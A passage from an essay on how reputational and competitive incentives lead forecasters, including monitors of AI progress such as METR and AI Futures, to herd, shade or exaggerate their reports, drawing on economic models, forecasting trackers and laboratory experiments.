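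Agreement of this kind is also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasise, because it rests on so little evidence. If a company in the example released data that pointed to an acceleration and was as reliable as one monitor's, the public probability would return to 30% and the next monitor would again report honestly. A fairly small piece of news can therefore change expert opinion suddenly.

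The problem would disappear here if the monitors all reported at once. Each would face the 30% prior and report its data honestly, and the public would work out the 63% from their reports. In their main paper on reputational cheap talk, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that experts with independent signals who report simultaneously behave as if each were alone. This holds even if they care how they compare with their rivals, because one expert's report can't change, on average, the audience's eventual opinion of the others. The proof assumes that experts weigh each possible outcome by its probability, and it excludes winner-take-all contests for the best reputation. Reporting simultaneously also doesn't help if the prior is already too extreme for honesty, as it is at 5%.

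Correlation still strengthens herding, and in some cases herding can't happen without it. For example, experts who study separate questions herd only if their signals are correlated. Suppose one evaluator examines Anthropic and another examines Google, and the two companies' rates of progress are unrelated. The first evaluator's report then provides no information about Google, but if good evaluators tend to get similar results, the second evaluator would still look better by matching it. Ottaviani and Sørensen doubt that signals about unrelated questions would be correlated. Evaluators who used the same test suite at both companies might be an exception, since a flaw in the tests would affect both results. Herding also requires correlation when experts occasionally get conclusive evidence, which no number of earlier reports could outweigh.

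### How to tell the two motives apart

An outsider can't tell from the reports alone whether experts agree to protect their reputations or because they learn from each other. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the two motives can produce identical behaviour when experts receive independent signals that each take one of two values. The second monitor in the example thought an acceleration was only 30% likely, so "no acceleration" was also its honest best guess. Experts may also agree without influencing each other, because they have read the same news.

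One way to test whether experts agree to protect their reputations is to remove that motive and see whether they still agree. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) discusses comparing anonymous surveys of forecasters with surveys that publish their names. Anonymity should make forecasts diverge if forecasters were protecting their reputations, but not if they were learning from each other. *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* (Roider and Voskort, 2016) reports a similar comparison in a laboratory market. A sizable fraction of investors followed an established trend even without a reputational incentive, so copying alone is poor evidence of concern for reputation.

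Correlated information can also help distinguish experts who follow the herd to protect their reputations from those who follow it to learn. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, uses a model to predict that experts protecting their reputations herd more when their information is highly correlated. Experts who are trying to learn should herd less in that case, because a monitor learns little from another's report if it knows they have both seen the same data.

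Herding also depends on the form of the reports. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) discusses the criticism that herds in the basic cascade model disappear once people can choose how much to invest, instead of all or nothing. In the three-monitor example, the second monitor could honestly publish "30%", whereas with calm data it would have published about 3%. The third monitor could then tell that the second had seen alarming data, add its own alarming data and publish 63%. If monitors publish probabilities and still all end up close to 10%, the cascade model can't easily explain it. Reputation can, because it gives monitors a reason to publish the expected answer even when they report probabilities.

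Chari and Kehoe respond to this criticism by arguing that herding still occurs if investors can choose when to act instead of moving in a fixed order. AI monitors mostly choose their own publication dates, so numerical forecasts may protect them from herding less than the simple model implies.

### When disagreeing pays

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second expert doesn't mind if the first also looks smart. In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) assume instead that an expert is most valuable when they are the only smart one. If this extra value is large enough, the second expert always contradicts the first. Otherwise, herding may result.

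The table's middle column gives rough thresholds, assuming that a poor monitor is worth nothing and that the audience takes reports at face value. If being the only good monitor is worth more than about 2.5 times as much as being one of two, a second monitor gains by contradicting the first report when its own data contradict it. If it is worth more than about 11 times as much, the second monitor gains by contradicting the first even when their data agree. Reports from a monitor known to dissent every time would be as uninformative as if it always agreed.

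*Effects of Asymmetric Payoffs and Information Cost in Sequential Information Revelation Games* (Yoon, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion without any beliefs about skill. Two forecasters with equally good information each get 1 if both are right and −1 if both are wrong. If only one is right, that forecaster gains γ and the other loses φ, where both amounts are greater than 1. When the second forecaster's signal contradicts the first forecast, both answers are equally likely to be right, so agreeing is worth 0 on average and dissenting is worth (γ − φ)/2. The second forecaster therefore copies the first whenever the penalty for being wrong alone exceeds the reward for being right alone. If the reward is larger and the information is good, the second forecaster reports truthfully. If the reward is larger but the information is poor, the second forecaster dissents even when their own signal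 agrees with the first forecast.

A taste for dissent may even strengthen herding. If people know that experts like to differ, they will assume that an expert who agrees had strong evidence. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) describes a model in which this assumption makes each agreement more persuasive to later experts. Experts who like to differ could therefore be quicker to copy one another than experts who like to conform.

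Experts who know something about their own skill have another reason to dissent. Suppose the second of the two monitors in the table has private reasons to think it is good. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that, if good monitors see the same thing, it can credibly contradict the first only if those reasons put its chance of being good at 67% or more. If the monitors' errors are independent, 55% is enough. When such monitors do dissent, some less promising ones also contradict the first report to seem confident, and they do so more often than their evidence justifies.

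### Does a good reputation make experts braver?

Theorists disagree about whether a good reputation makes experts herd more or less. Yoon expects well-regarded experts to herd more, for much the same reason that Lukyanov and Vlasova expect them to play it safe. In *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, experts with high reputations herd less because they trust their own signals more and can better survive a bad outcome. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) also describes conditions under which fund managers with good reputations gather their own information while those with poor reputations copy others.

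To test its prediction, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award. This is a better test than comparing famous analysts with obscure ones, who may differ in skill. The overall results fit the model. Yoon's argument could still apply to AI, however, because a monitor known mainly for a single announcement about AI acceleration may not be able to recover from a bad call as an analyst who issues many forecasts can.

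In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples with correlated signals, the second expert to speak is more likely to herd if the first is highly regarded, because contradicting a respected expert makes the second look wrong. If this applies to AI, a little-known monitor would be especially reluctant to contradict METR.

### What AI monitors have in common

AI monitoring resembles these models in several ways. One is that many monitors use the same measurements. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explained its author's change of forecast by citing METR's time horizons, which had been doubling roughly every 3.5 months in 2025, and demonstrations the author had seen. AI Futures, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also uses time horizons in its forecasting model. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combined them with other methods, including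 one based on how much AI speeds up coding, and each author chose how to weight the methods.

If time horizons turned out to be misleading, everyone who relied on them would be wrong in the same direction and could point out that the others were wrong too. Scharfstein and Stein made a similar assumption about smart managers. Shared data can mislead readers even when nobody is herding. Starting from a 30% prior, three independent alarming signals of the kind in the example would justify a probability of about 96%, but three monitors reading the same alarming data set would justify only 63%. Readers who counted the reports without checking whether they shared data would be far too confident.

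Monitors do have some independent evidence. METR has seen internal company data that outside forecasters have not, and the Redwood author cited first-hand observations. Reports based on such evidence add more information than another extrapolation of the time-horizon chart would.

Staff also move between organisations, taking their methods and opinions with them. Cotra did, as did Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the *AI 2027* forecasts before co-writing METR's review of Anthropic's August report. Forecasters at different organisations also discuss each other's work before publishing. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures explained the *AI 2027* models in person to five of its forecasters in Berkeley. Such meetings may have improved the forecasts, but they make it harder to treat the forecasts as independent evidence.

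Published forecasts become reference points for later ones. AI Futures announced in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it tentatively planned to publish new forecasts every quarter. Regular updates let readers see how a forecaster's views change, but anyone publishing in between also knows which number they can expect theirs to be compared with. A second monitor would therefore often know the first one's answer and share some of its data, although this doesn't prove that monitors herd.

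### Deference in AI forecasts

People who forecast AI progress have worried about this for years. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected, but did not claim to know, that most people who gave a date for advanced AI had not worked it out for themselves. They might be treating each other's dates as independent opinions when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

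In the comments on Clarke's post, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When he asked why, they said they knew a lot of smart people who thought so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Gaensbauer had forgotten what the threshold was but remembered that AI reached it about a year later. If his memory is right, more than a dozen apparently separate opinions came largely from one well-informed source. Because the forecast was correct, his story illustrates how forecasts can spread, but it doesn't show that copying made this one less accurate.

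There is better evidence that some forecasters deliberately learn from each other. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks 15 forecasts by individuals and groups. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier, while several others moved theirs later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The tracker's author was among them, and wrote in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* that seeing how others had updated gave intuitions about where forecasts were heading: "I take that as evidence that I should update now". Learning like this can start a cascade, though the author may well have been right to update.

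The tracker does not show how much of the movement came from copying. It rounds forecasts to four dates, which hides who moved first, and the forecasters did not all define their target the same way. They were also reacting to some of the same events. Redwood's author wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had been well above expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had beaten expectations again. Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Two colleagues who saw the same new models might have made those changes without influencing each other.

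Separating these explanations requires knowing what each forecaster thought before taking the others' views into account. At least one forecaster has tried to report this. In a comment on Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026), the forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development in less than five years, and said the stated probabilities were closer to a personal view than to one that included other people's opinions, "to avoid deference cascades". Including those opinions would have made the median date somewhat later. The forecaster added that the two views were hard to separate completely, because the personal one came from talking to many other people.

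## When experts exaggerate

Shading and herding both pull reports toward what people already expect. Other incentives lead experts to claim more than their evidence supports. Experts might exaggerate to beat their rivals or to seem sure of their own skill, and in both cases they still want people to think they are accurate. They might also exaggerate to get something else, such as attention, funding, sales or a policy change.

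### Winning a forecasting contest

A forecasting contest rewards only the most accurate forecaster. *The Wall Street Journal* ran a well-known one for economists, ranking them every six months and usually publishing an article about the winner. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that rankings matter even without a prize, because it is easier to remember who came first than how large each forecaster's error was.

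In their contest model, very many forecasters publish at once, and those who hit the true figure share the prize. A forecaster's expected winnings are the chance that its forecast is right divided by the share of rivals who would also be right. The honest estimate is the most likely to be right. But honest rivals all give the prior some weight, so their forecasts cluster near it, and fewer of them are right when the true figure is far from the prior.

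In the speed-up example, the prior mean was 1.2, the monitor's data indicated 2.0, and its honest estimate was 1.6. With a prior standard deviation of 0.4 and honest rivals, a true figure of 1.6 would produce only about 61% as many winners as a true figure of 1.2, and a true figure of 2.0 about 14% as many. If the monitor reports slightly more than 1.6, its chance of being right hardly changes, because a bell curve is flat at its peak, but it would share a win with noticeably fewer rivals.

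The best reply to honest rivals in this example is to report the raw signal, 2.0. But if everyone reported raw signals, forecasts would no longer crowd around 1.2, and the best report would be 1.6 again. In equilibrium, forecasters settle in between and report Cs + (1 − C)μ, where s is the signal, μ is the prior mean, and

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/2ν

As before, τ is the precision of the signal and ν is the precision of the prior. When the two are equal, C is about 0.62 and the monitor reports about 1.69. The table compares that report with the honest report and the shaded report, which is what the monitor would give if it cared only about its reputation and its audience took the report at face value.

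| Precision of the data relative to the prior | Shaded report | Honest report | Contest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Equal | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.69 |
| Three times | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.83 |

Of these three cases, the contest adds the most exaggeration when the data are weakest. A forecaster with poor data has an honest estimate close to the crowd's, and so gains the most by moving away from the crowd. If the forecaster's data were less than about 62% as precise as the prior, there would be no best reply to honest rivals, because a more extreme forecast would always do better.

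A reader who knew that the monitor was competing could undo the exaggeration. Dividing the gap between 1.69 and 1.2 by 0.62, then adding the result to 1.2, recovers the signal of 2.0, from which the reader can work out the honest estimate of 1.6. A contest therefore destroys less information than a reputational motive that reduces the report to "faster than expected". But a reader who takes 1.69 at face value will overestimate the speed-up.

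### Competing with probabilities

Contests distort probabilities much more than they distort the figures in the table. Suppose ten forecasters all think there is a 30% chance that AI progress has accelerated, and the prize goes to whoever's published probability is closest to what happens. If some rivals publish 0% and others publish 100%, anyone who publishes 30% is sure to lose. In equilibrium, three forecasters publish 100% and seven publish 0%, and each has a one in ten chance of winning. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves that forecasters with the same information always go to such extremes once there are enough of them. As their number grows, the share of forecasters who publish each extreme approaches the probability they all assign to that outcome.

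The ten forecasts average 30%, which is what each forecaster believes. But a reader who looks only at the winner will find someone who was certain and right, even though that person knew no more than the other nine.

The result changes when there are few competitors, as there are in AI monitoring. They may all rule out an event that they consider unlikely but possible. For example, if only two or three forecasters shared the 30% belief, all of them would publish 0%. If one of three published 100% instead, their chance of winning would be 30%, slightly less than the one-third chance they have in a three-way tie.

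Most forecasters care about their accuracy as well as their rank. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they truly believe. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who are scored this way but also want to do better than someone else, and finds that they typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%.

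A simplified version shows why. Suppose a monitor loses the square of its forecast error, which is at most 1, and gains 0.5 if it beats a rival whose forecast is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The higher forecast wins if an acceleration happens, and the lower one wins if it doesn't. A monitor therefore wants to be above its rival if it thinks an acceleration is more likely than not, and below if it thinks one is unlikely. A monitor that puts the chance at 63% publishes 70%, while one that puts it at 17% publishes 1%.

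In the earlier example, a monitor with a 5% prior saw alarming data and raised its belief to 17%. Competition leads it to publish about the same number it would honestly have published if the data had been calm. Lichtendahl and Winkler would call this exaggeration because the published number is closer to zero than the monitor's belief, but for anyone relying on the warning, it's an understatement. Competition over probabilities strengthens a warning only if the monitor already thinks the event is more likely than not.

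Well-calibrated forecasters, for whom events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time, will look overconfident if they compete in this way. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision-maker can still form accurate beliefs by adjusting for the competition, but this requires knowing how much the forecasters care about winning.

Witkowski, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that forecasters can often improve their chance of the top score by reporting more extreme beliefs than they hold. Scoring many questions together may limit this problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) points out that someone who exaggerates on only a few of many questions stays close to honest on average. But this helps little when the audience remembers a monitor for a single question, such as whether AI research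 has sped up.

### Showing confidence in one's own skill

When experts know more about their own ability than their audience does, they have a reason to be bold, because better information justifies moving further from the prior.

In the speed-up example, suppose a good monitor has data three times as precise as the prior, and a poor one has data a third as precise. If both report honestly, the good monitor will publish a figure above 1.8 in about 4% of its reports, and the poor one in about one report in 740. An audience that initially thought the two types equally likely would be about 97% sure that such a figure came from the good monitor. A poor monitor with an honest estimate of 1.5 could therefore look much better for a while by publishing 1.9.

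In *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (1994), Trueman mainly studied caution, showing that stock analysts tend to release forecasts too close to prior expectations and to those of other analysts. Later writers took from his work the idea that an extreme forecast can indicate precise information. In 1996, the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole modeled the resulting incentive to exaggerate. In their model, managers know how good their information is, and the market judges them by their decisions without ever learning what the right decision was, so managers are not penalized when a bold decision is wrong.

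If the truth does come out, a bold report can also expose a large error. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that experts who care about their absolute accuracy will be cautious if they don't know their own ability, and will exaggerate if they know it well enough. Marinovic and colleagues add that the balance between caution and exaggeration depends on how settled opinion is. Departing from the average guess is more impressive when people broadly agree than when they have little idea what the answer will be, because only someone with very good evidence would honestly depart from a firm consensus.

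These models give different predictions about who will be boldest. Ottaviani and Sørensen's reasoning suggests that newcomers, who don't yet know how good they are, will be cautious and that veterans will exaggerate. Prendergast and Stole predict the opposite for managers who repeatedly make decisions about the same unchanging situation. Early on, a manager can show confidence by reacting strongly to new information. Later, a large change of course would amount to admitting that the earlier decisions were poor.

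As in Prendergast and Stole's model, people may judge an AI monitor long before they know the truth. Few monitors have had enough practice to know how well they recognise an acceleration, but they may still believe they are good at it. An overconfident monitor gives its own evidence too much weight even if it isn't trying to impress anyone, and its published figures look the same as those of a monitor that exaggerates on purpose.

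### When the two pressures balance

Most experts presumably want both to look well informed and to beat their rivals. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two aims by multiplying the payoffs:

U = (reputational payoff)^δ × (contest payoff)^(1 − δ)

Here δ is the weight on reputation, from 0 to 1, and θ = δ/(1 − δ) is that weight relative to the weight on winning. The reputational payoff falls as the signal that the audience infers from the report gets further from the truth. The contest payoff is the same as before. In equilibrium, the forecaster gives its signal the weight

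α = (√(τ² + 4ντ − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ)/2ν

When θ is zero, this is the contest formula. As θ rises, the forecaster gives its own evidence less weight, and it reports honestly at exactly one point:

θ = τν/[2(τ + ν)]

Measuring the speed-up example in units of the prior's standard deviation makes both precisions equal 1. The monitor then reports honestly only if θ is 0.25, a 20% weight on reputation, and its report is 1.6. With no weight on reputation it reports 1.69, and with a one-third weight about 1.49. As the weight approaches one half, the report falls to 1.2. Above one half, no exact figure can reveal the monitor's evidence, and the monitor can send only a vague message. These percentages depend on how the model measures reputation, so they aren't estimates of how much weight real monitors put on reputation.

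A monitor is honest only if the pressures on it cancel, and nothing in the model pushes its weights toward the point where that happens. Even with the right weights, it would be honest only with data of one particular quality. Given data three times as precise as the prior, the monitor with a 20% weight on reputation would overstate slightly, reporting 1.81 where its honest estimate was 1.8. With data only a third as precise, it couldn't credibly publish an exact figure. The same monitor might therefore be vague about early signs of an acceleration and then overstate the stronger evidence that followed.

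Competition can also make reports more informative. When only reputation matters, reports are vague because the monitor can move closer to the prior without penalty. A contest penalizes such moves, since the monitor wins only if the published figure is right. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that committing to judge forecasters only against each other might therefore produce more informative forecasts. The figures would be too bold, but an audience that knew the forecasters' incentives could correct them.

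### Attention and other interests

Forecasters in a contest exaggerate in whichever direction their evidence points. A monitor whose data indicated that research was running at 0.8 times its old speed would honestly estimate 1.0 but publish about 0.95 to win. Over many forecasts these errors cancel out, as they do for cautious forecasters.

Experts who want a particular outcome, such as more sales or strict rules, slant every report in the same direction, whatever the evidence shows. Marinovic and colleagues extend their model to an audience that rewards forecasters for erring in a particular direction, as an investment bank might reward an analyst for optimism about its clients. The forecasts are then wrong on average. The bias grows with the reward and with the precision of the forecaster's own information, but shrinks as public information becomes more precise.

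Attention is harder to classify because it can go to people who seem accurate. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) note that the public often evaluates forecasts only after something extreme has happened. They simulated a perfect forecaster, who made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist", who added 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's forecasts, on a scale where outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Across all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But for the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was 1.16 and the perfect forecaster's was 1.35, so people who checked forecasts only after such extreme events would have preferred the extremist.

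The monitor with two possible answers would always warn, even with data that suggested no acceleration, if people checked its answer only when AI progress turned out to have accelerated. Having warned would then improve its reputation, and having denied an acceleration would damage it. If progress had not accelerated, nobody would check, so a false warning would do it no harm. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, where people check only warnings, the same monitor would have to be more than 80% sure of an acceleration before warning. Much of the disagreement about whether reputation makes experts timid or alarmist stems from different assumptions about what prompts people to check.

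Both kinds of checking seem plausible for AI. When a warning names a date, journalists may write a follow-up article once the date arrives. After a sudden jump in what AI can do, they look for people who predicted it, and may wrongly conclude that those people have good judgement. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme events, so the few who got a rare event right will include many of them.

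Impatience has a similar effect on forecasts of when something will happen. A forecaster who expects AI to reach some milestone within two years could be proved right next month, but can't be proved wrong until the two years are up. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that people who prefer early rewards then have a reason to overstate the chance. If P is the true probability that the event happens by the deadline, P₁ the probability that it happens early, and r the extra value placed on an early reward, the best forecast under a common scoring rule is

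G = (P + P₁r)/(1 + P₁r)

Suppose the milestone has a 15% chance of arriving in the first year and a 15% chance in the second, and the forecaster values a reward after one year 1.5 times as much as a reward after two. The true chance is 30%, but the forecaster does best by reporting about 35%. Hoga and Lehmann found a gap in this direction on the forecasting site Metaculus, where events of this kind that happened 70% of the time received forecasts averaging about 79%. Their argument also covers informal reputations, such as that of a commentator whose prediction on social media comes true early. But for AI questions that can be settled early only by the event failing to happen, the same impatience leads forecasters to understate the chance.

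### Are AI companies' warnings marketing?

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who worked on safety there, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. The publicity revived an old accusation that such warnings are advertising.

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls AI companies' warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of a technology. He argues that journalists give the companies valuable free publicity by repeating their predictions, and that the public can't tell a warning of real danger from promotion before a share sale. When the same companies ask for regulation, people suspect them of wanting rules that would burden their rivals. Jones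 still considers AI-built biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure serious risks, and complains that round-number predictions of extinction distract from them.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article for the magazine *Prospect*, Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptional men building machines beyond ordinary understanding, and have done it so well that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He objects to letting the industry frame the debate and to journalists assuming that the people who build AI must know best what it will do.

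Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He also points to people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. Some company leaders were also worried before they had AI products to sell. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, took part in a long recorded discussion of the danger in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

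Alexander gives strong evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to sell products. A motive that appeared after 2015 can't explain what Amodei thought in 2013. Giving up shares is also more convincing than a warning alone, because someone who didn't believe the warning would be unlikely to give them up. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing theory.

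But a sincere warning can still be wrong, and Ball already allows that people in the industry may believe what they say. The survey doesn't settle the dispute either, since academics may have formed their opinions from the same few sources as everyone else. A company whose leaders sincerely fear AI can still announce its most frightening results when it suits the company. Ball's account also has a weakness, because he describes the story as imposed by the industry but lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking among those who told it years ago.

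The critics' commercial argument applies only weakly to independent monitors. METR has no model to sell and no rivals to burden with regulation, although it competes for readers and donations, and reporting that AI progress is accelerating probably helps attract both. Ball's concern about who counts as an expert applies more directly. Many monitors come from the same circles as the people they assess, and a belief common in those circles could affect their judgement even if none of them stood to gain from it.

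Alexander's reply doesn't clear the monitors of exaggeration, because it addresses whether people believe in the danger, and a monitor that believed in it could still publish 1.69 instead of 1.6. An estimate of how fast AI research is going is also easier to check than a forecast of extinction, since it can turn out to be wrong while its author is still publishing. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction will never be marked down for it, because survival is compatible with the forecast and extinction would leave no one to judge it.

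We can learn more about monitors' motives from how they revise their estimates than from this argument over extinction. Someone who wanted only to alarm people would have little reason to announce that progress had been slower than expected. Greenblatt did roughly that in August 2025, and several of the forecasters FutureSearch tracks pushed their dates back that year. These revisions count against a constant wish to alarm, but they don't rule out a contest in which forecasters gain as readily by overstating a slowdown as by overstating a speed-up.

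## What experiments and forecasting records show

An outsider who sees only an expert's published figure can't tell whether the expert toned it down, exaggerated it or believed it. Researchers can get around this in a laboratory by supplying the expert's evidence themselves, so they know what an honest report would be. With professional forecasters, they can look for patterns in the errors that honest forecasts wouldn't produce.

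### A test with coloured balls

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested a two-answer version of reputational cheap talk on 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan. In each round, a computer drew a ball with a coloured shell and a hidden core from one of two equally likely urns. The core's colour was the truth, and the shell's colour was the reporter's private signal about it. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn, while their colours were unrelated in the uninformative urn. Nobody knew which urn the computer had used.

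The reporter announced a colour. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The reporter earned one euro cent for each percentage point of that estimate, and so gained only by seeming well informed. Evaluators gained only by judging reporters correctly, and a scoring rule gave them their best chance of a reward if they stated what they really believed.

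Blue was always the more likely answer, with a prior probability of 60% in some rounds and 80% in others. Reporters had to announce a blue shell truthfully but could announce an orange shell as blue, and they decided before each draw whether they would. The experiment therefore measured how often people hid evidence for the less likely answer, but it could not detect exaggeration.

The table shows what a reporter with an orange shell could expect to earn from an evaluator who believed every report, and how often experienced reporters chose to be truthful.

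| | Blue 60% likely | Blue 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the core is orange, given an orange shell | 67% | 43% |
| Expected pay for truthfully reporting orange | 44 cents | 29 cents |
| Expected pay for reporting blue instead | 22 cents | 38 cents |
| Truthful plans with human evaluators | 49% | 37% |
| Truthful plans with trusting computer evaluators | 66% | 34% |

As the theory predicts, people told the truth more often when the answer was less certain beforehand. But about half of their plans were dishonest even in the 60% rounds, where a trusting evaluator would have paid twice as much for the truth. The human evaluators were less trusting, and given their actual assessments, honesty after an orange shell paid only about 2 cents more than lying.

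To test how much this distrust mattered, Meloso and colleagues had another 47 reporters face computers that treated every report as honest. Honesty rose to about two thirds in the 60% rounds and hardly changed in the 80% rounds, where lying was still advantageous. A further 48 reporters faced computers that started out neutral and learned from the reports they received. These reporters behaved just as others had with humans. In the 60% rounds they lied nearly half the time at first, so the computers never learned to treat their reports as reliable, and honesty never brought much benefit. An AI monitor whose audience already suspects it of slanting its reports could be in the same position, because that audience would give it little credit for being candid.

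In a 2019 version of the paper, Meloso and colleagues noted that around a third of reports were truthful even when lying paid better, which standard theory had not predicted. In the 80% rounds with human evaluators, a reporter gave up about 10 cents by truthfully announcing an orange shell. Some people apparently dislike lying enough to give up money to avoid it. 30% of reporters were mostly truthful at both levels of uncertainty, while 41% mostly lied at both. Only 15% mostly switched from truth to lies when the expected answer became more certain, as the theory predicts.

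The other surprise was that evaluators reacted too strongly to whether a report was right. In the 80% rounds, many "blue" reports were lies, so a wrong one was weak evidence about the urn. Given how reporters behaved, evaluators should still have put the chance that the urn was informative at 44%, but their average assessment was 30%. In the 60% rounds, the correct figure was 40% and the average was 35%. Evaluators seem to have treated a correct report as a sign of honesty and an incorrect one as a sign of lying.

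That mistake reduced the gain from dishonesty. If evaluators had judged every report correctly, hiding an orange shell in the 80% rounds would have gained about 22 cents. It gained only 10 cents because they were too harsh on wrong "blue" reports and too lenient on wrong "orange" ones. An audience that is too harsh on experts who wrongly gave the expected answer may therefore get more candour than a perfectly rational one, although in this experiment hiding an orange shell still earned more than reporting it.

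### Sounding sure

A later experiment suggests that reputation can change how experts describe their conclusions without changing what they decide. In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) assigned 282 people to be committee members or evaluators. Each two-person committee decided whether to approve a risky project. Each member received a signal about the project, which was always correct if the member was able and random if not. When the signals conflicted, at least one member was not able. Approving the project in that case lost money on average, but it made the committee look as though its members had agreed.

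In theory, committees that earned more when evaluators thought well of them would approve the project in about a third of these cases, and other committees would never approve it. In the experiment, the two groups approved it equally often.

Their statements differed much more. When members could say how confident they were in the decision, those with reputations at stake chose "very confident" 71% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Evaluators discounted this confidence, but only partly. A "very confident" statement raised their assessment by about 22 percentage points compared with a doubtful one when members had a reputation to protect, and by about 33 points when they did not. A monitor with the same motive might leave its central estimate of AI acceleration unchanged but cut the caveats around it.

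### Checking forecasts against their errors

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know what evidence a forecaster had. They usually test for honesty by checking whether forecasts are correlated with their errors (the forecast minus the outcome), because honest forecasts are not. If an economist's high forecasts usually turned out too high, the economist could improve them by lowering them a little, and an honest best estimate would already include that correction.

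The speed-up example shows how the test works. People expect AI research to be running at 1.2 times its old speed, and a monitor's data are as precise as that expectation. Suppose the data indicate 2.0 and 0.4 equally often. The true speed will then average 1.6 when the data indicate 2.0, and 0.8 when they indicate 0.4.

| Forecaster | Report when data indicate 2.0 | Average error | Report when data indicate 0.4 | Average error | Correlation of forecast and error |
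|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | None |
| Shading | 1.40 | −0.20 | 1.00 | +0.20 | Negative |
| Competing in a contest | 1.69 | +0.09 | 0.71 | −0.09 | Positive |

All three forecasters are right on average, so a researcher can detect the bias only by comparing the high forecasts with the low ones, not by checking for general optimism or pessimism.

Marinovic and colleagues describe a related test that Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati used in 2006. An honest forecast should be too high half the time, whether it lies above or below what people previously expected. In the example with a prior standard deviation of 0.4, the honest report of 1.6 would overshoot 50% of the time, the contest report of 1.69 about 63%, and the shaded report of 1.4 about 24%. Because the test counts overshoots without measuring their size, a few extreme forecasts can't dominate the result.

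Closely bunched forecasts are an unreliable sign of herding. Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasters also bunch together if their private evidence is weak, because they all rely mainly on the same public information. Forecasts also spread out in years that are hard to predict. In *Business Week*'s surveys of economists from 1972 to 2004, Ottaviani and Sørensen found somewhat more disagreement about growth in years when the average forecast was further from the truth.

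The error test can't distinguish overconfidence from deliberate exaggeration, or underconfidence from deliberate understatement. Vague reports such as "faster than expected" can also pass the test because their errors cancel out, so passing is weak evidence of candour.

### What economists and stock analysts do

Most evidence from this kind of test points to exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of stock analysts by Eric Zitzewitz (2001) and by Bernhardt and colleagues, and describe the positive correlation between forecasts and errors as strong. Chen and Jiang (2005) also found that analysts gave too much weight to their private information. These results fit the contest model better than the model of cautious experts.

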